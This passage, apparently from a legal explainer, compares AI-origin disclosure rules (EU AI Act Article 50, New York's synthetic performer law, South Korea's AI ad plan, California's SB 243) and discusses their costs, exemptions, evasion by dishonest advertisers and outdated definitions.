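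Article 26 also does not strictly depend on AI origin. It covers any software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. According to the law firm Bristows, which Dolejš cites, it could therefore apply to a reordering tool that follows fixed rules and contains no AI.

### Rules that apply because AI is involved

Other lawmakers have started from the technology itself.

| Rule | Who must do what | From when |
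|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. | 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Whoever makes an ad conspicuously discloses any AI-made performer they know it contains. | 9 June 2026 |
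| South Korea's plan for AI ads | People who make, edit or post AI-made photos or videos as ads label them, and platforms check that they do. | The government announced it in December 2025 for early 2026, but it depended on changes to the law. |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots disclose that they are AI where users might be misled, follow a suicide-prevention protocol and remind known minors to take breaks. | 1 January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |

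The later EU deadline came from the Digital Omnibus, a package that changed several dates in the AI Act. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an update from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the new transparency duties and the revised timetable.

Readers cannot reliably spot AI-written reviews, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss most AI-made fakes. Article 50 addresses this with machine-readable marks that let software recognise AI-made content. If advertisers left the marks in place, the ASA could use its monitoring system to estimate how many ads are AI-made and how many of those are misleading. The marks show where content came from but not whether it is true.

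New York's law covers cases with no deceived buyer. If a shop photographs a real dress, uses AI to put it on a woman who does not exist, and delivers a dress that looks the same, the customer has little to complain about. The models and actors the shop did not hire lose out, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported the law. Victims who are not customers can also suffer much worse harm, as in San Francisco's case against the "undressing" websites. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, so an EU authority would not need to look for a misled consumer.

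South Korean officials were responding to sellers who used AI-made doctors and other fake experts to promote food and medicines, a harm too widespread to prove one ad at a time. The food and drug ministry identified more than 96,700 illegal online ads for such products in 2024, not all of them made with AI. Proving that an AI label is missing is quicker than testing each health claim, provided the authorities can show that AI made the video. The government also planned faster takedowns and damages of up to five times the loss. Its separate AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, already requires AI companies to tell users about generative AI, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year.

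California's SB 243 reflects the **need to act before harm**. An unfairness claim like Arizona's requires an actual or likely injury, but an operator violates SB 243 if it has no protocol for conversations about suicide, even if no user has been hurt. The operator must also publish that protocol. If it knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images in conversations with these users.

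But enforcement partly undoes this advantage, because individuals can sue only after a violation has injured them. They can then recover $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. California's attorney general could presumably act earlier under the state's Unfair Competition Law, the law San Francisco relied on. The EU has no comparable law yet, but Morrison Foerster reports that the proposed EU KIDS Act would impose age restrictions and safe-design requirements on AI chatbots as well as platforms.

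### What the labels cost

Origin-based rules apply to harmless content as well as harmful content. Article 50 requires disclosure of text only on matters of public interest, so the real Dana R. doesn't have to label a review that a chatbot wrote up for her. But the chatbot's provider has to mark the text, so a shopping site that automatically hid every marked review would hide her honest one. New York requires a disclosure for an invented woman smiling in a furniture ad, even if buyers don't care whether she is real. Honest advertisers could lose sales as a result if the drop in clicks that the NYU and Emory researchers measured holds more widely.

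Lawmakers have tried to limit the problem with exceptions, which make the rules fairer but also create more boundaries for lawyers to dispute. The AI Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing, and lets artists and satirists disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. New York exempts audio ads, AI translation of a human performer's speech, and ads for films or games that use the same synthetic performer.

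The sellers most likely to deceive customers can easily evade labelling laws. The people behind Henry's Boots, who ignored the ASA, would probably not have labelled Henry as AI-generated. Taking a screenshot of a picture can remove its hidden data, and retyping or rewording a text can remove its mark. New York's penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which may be less than a shop saves by not hiring a model. A shop is also liable only if it actually knew that the performer was synthetic, so one that asks its advertising agency no questions may have a defence. If honest companies label their ads and dishonest ones do not, customers may trust the unlabelled ads more, as participants did in one of the label experiments.

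The definitions may also become outdated. The AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Henry resembled no one in particular, so an advertiser could argue that his portrait was not a deepfake. New York's definition of a synthetic performer excludes anyone recognisable as an identifiable performer, so it would cover Henry but not an imitation of a famous footballer. Both definitions suited the problems legislators had in mind, but neither covers every AI-generated salesperson.

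SB 243 has a similar difficulty. It defines a companion chatbot by its human-like responses and its capacity to meet a user's social needs, and excludes bots used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT keeps some people company, but its maker can say that this isn't its purpose. The exclusion will also become harder to apply as shops give their customer service bots names, memories and friendly voices.

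Lawmakers have partly avoided these problems by putting effect-based tests inside the origin-based rules. The AI Act's duty to disclose a chatbot does not apply if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI, which is the same standard as consumer law's average consumer. SB 243 requires its general notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. These tests spare companies some unnecessary labels, but they bring back the case-by-case judgement that a simple labelling rule was supposed to avoid.

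Ageing definitions could also be made easier to update. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add new manipulative designs to the list of banned practices without a full new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but want the power to cover the whole list, not only its digital part, so that the Commission could ban a new trick in a shop as quickly as the same trick on a website.
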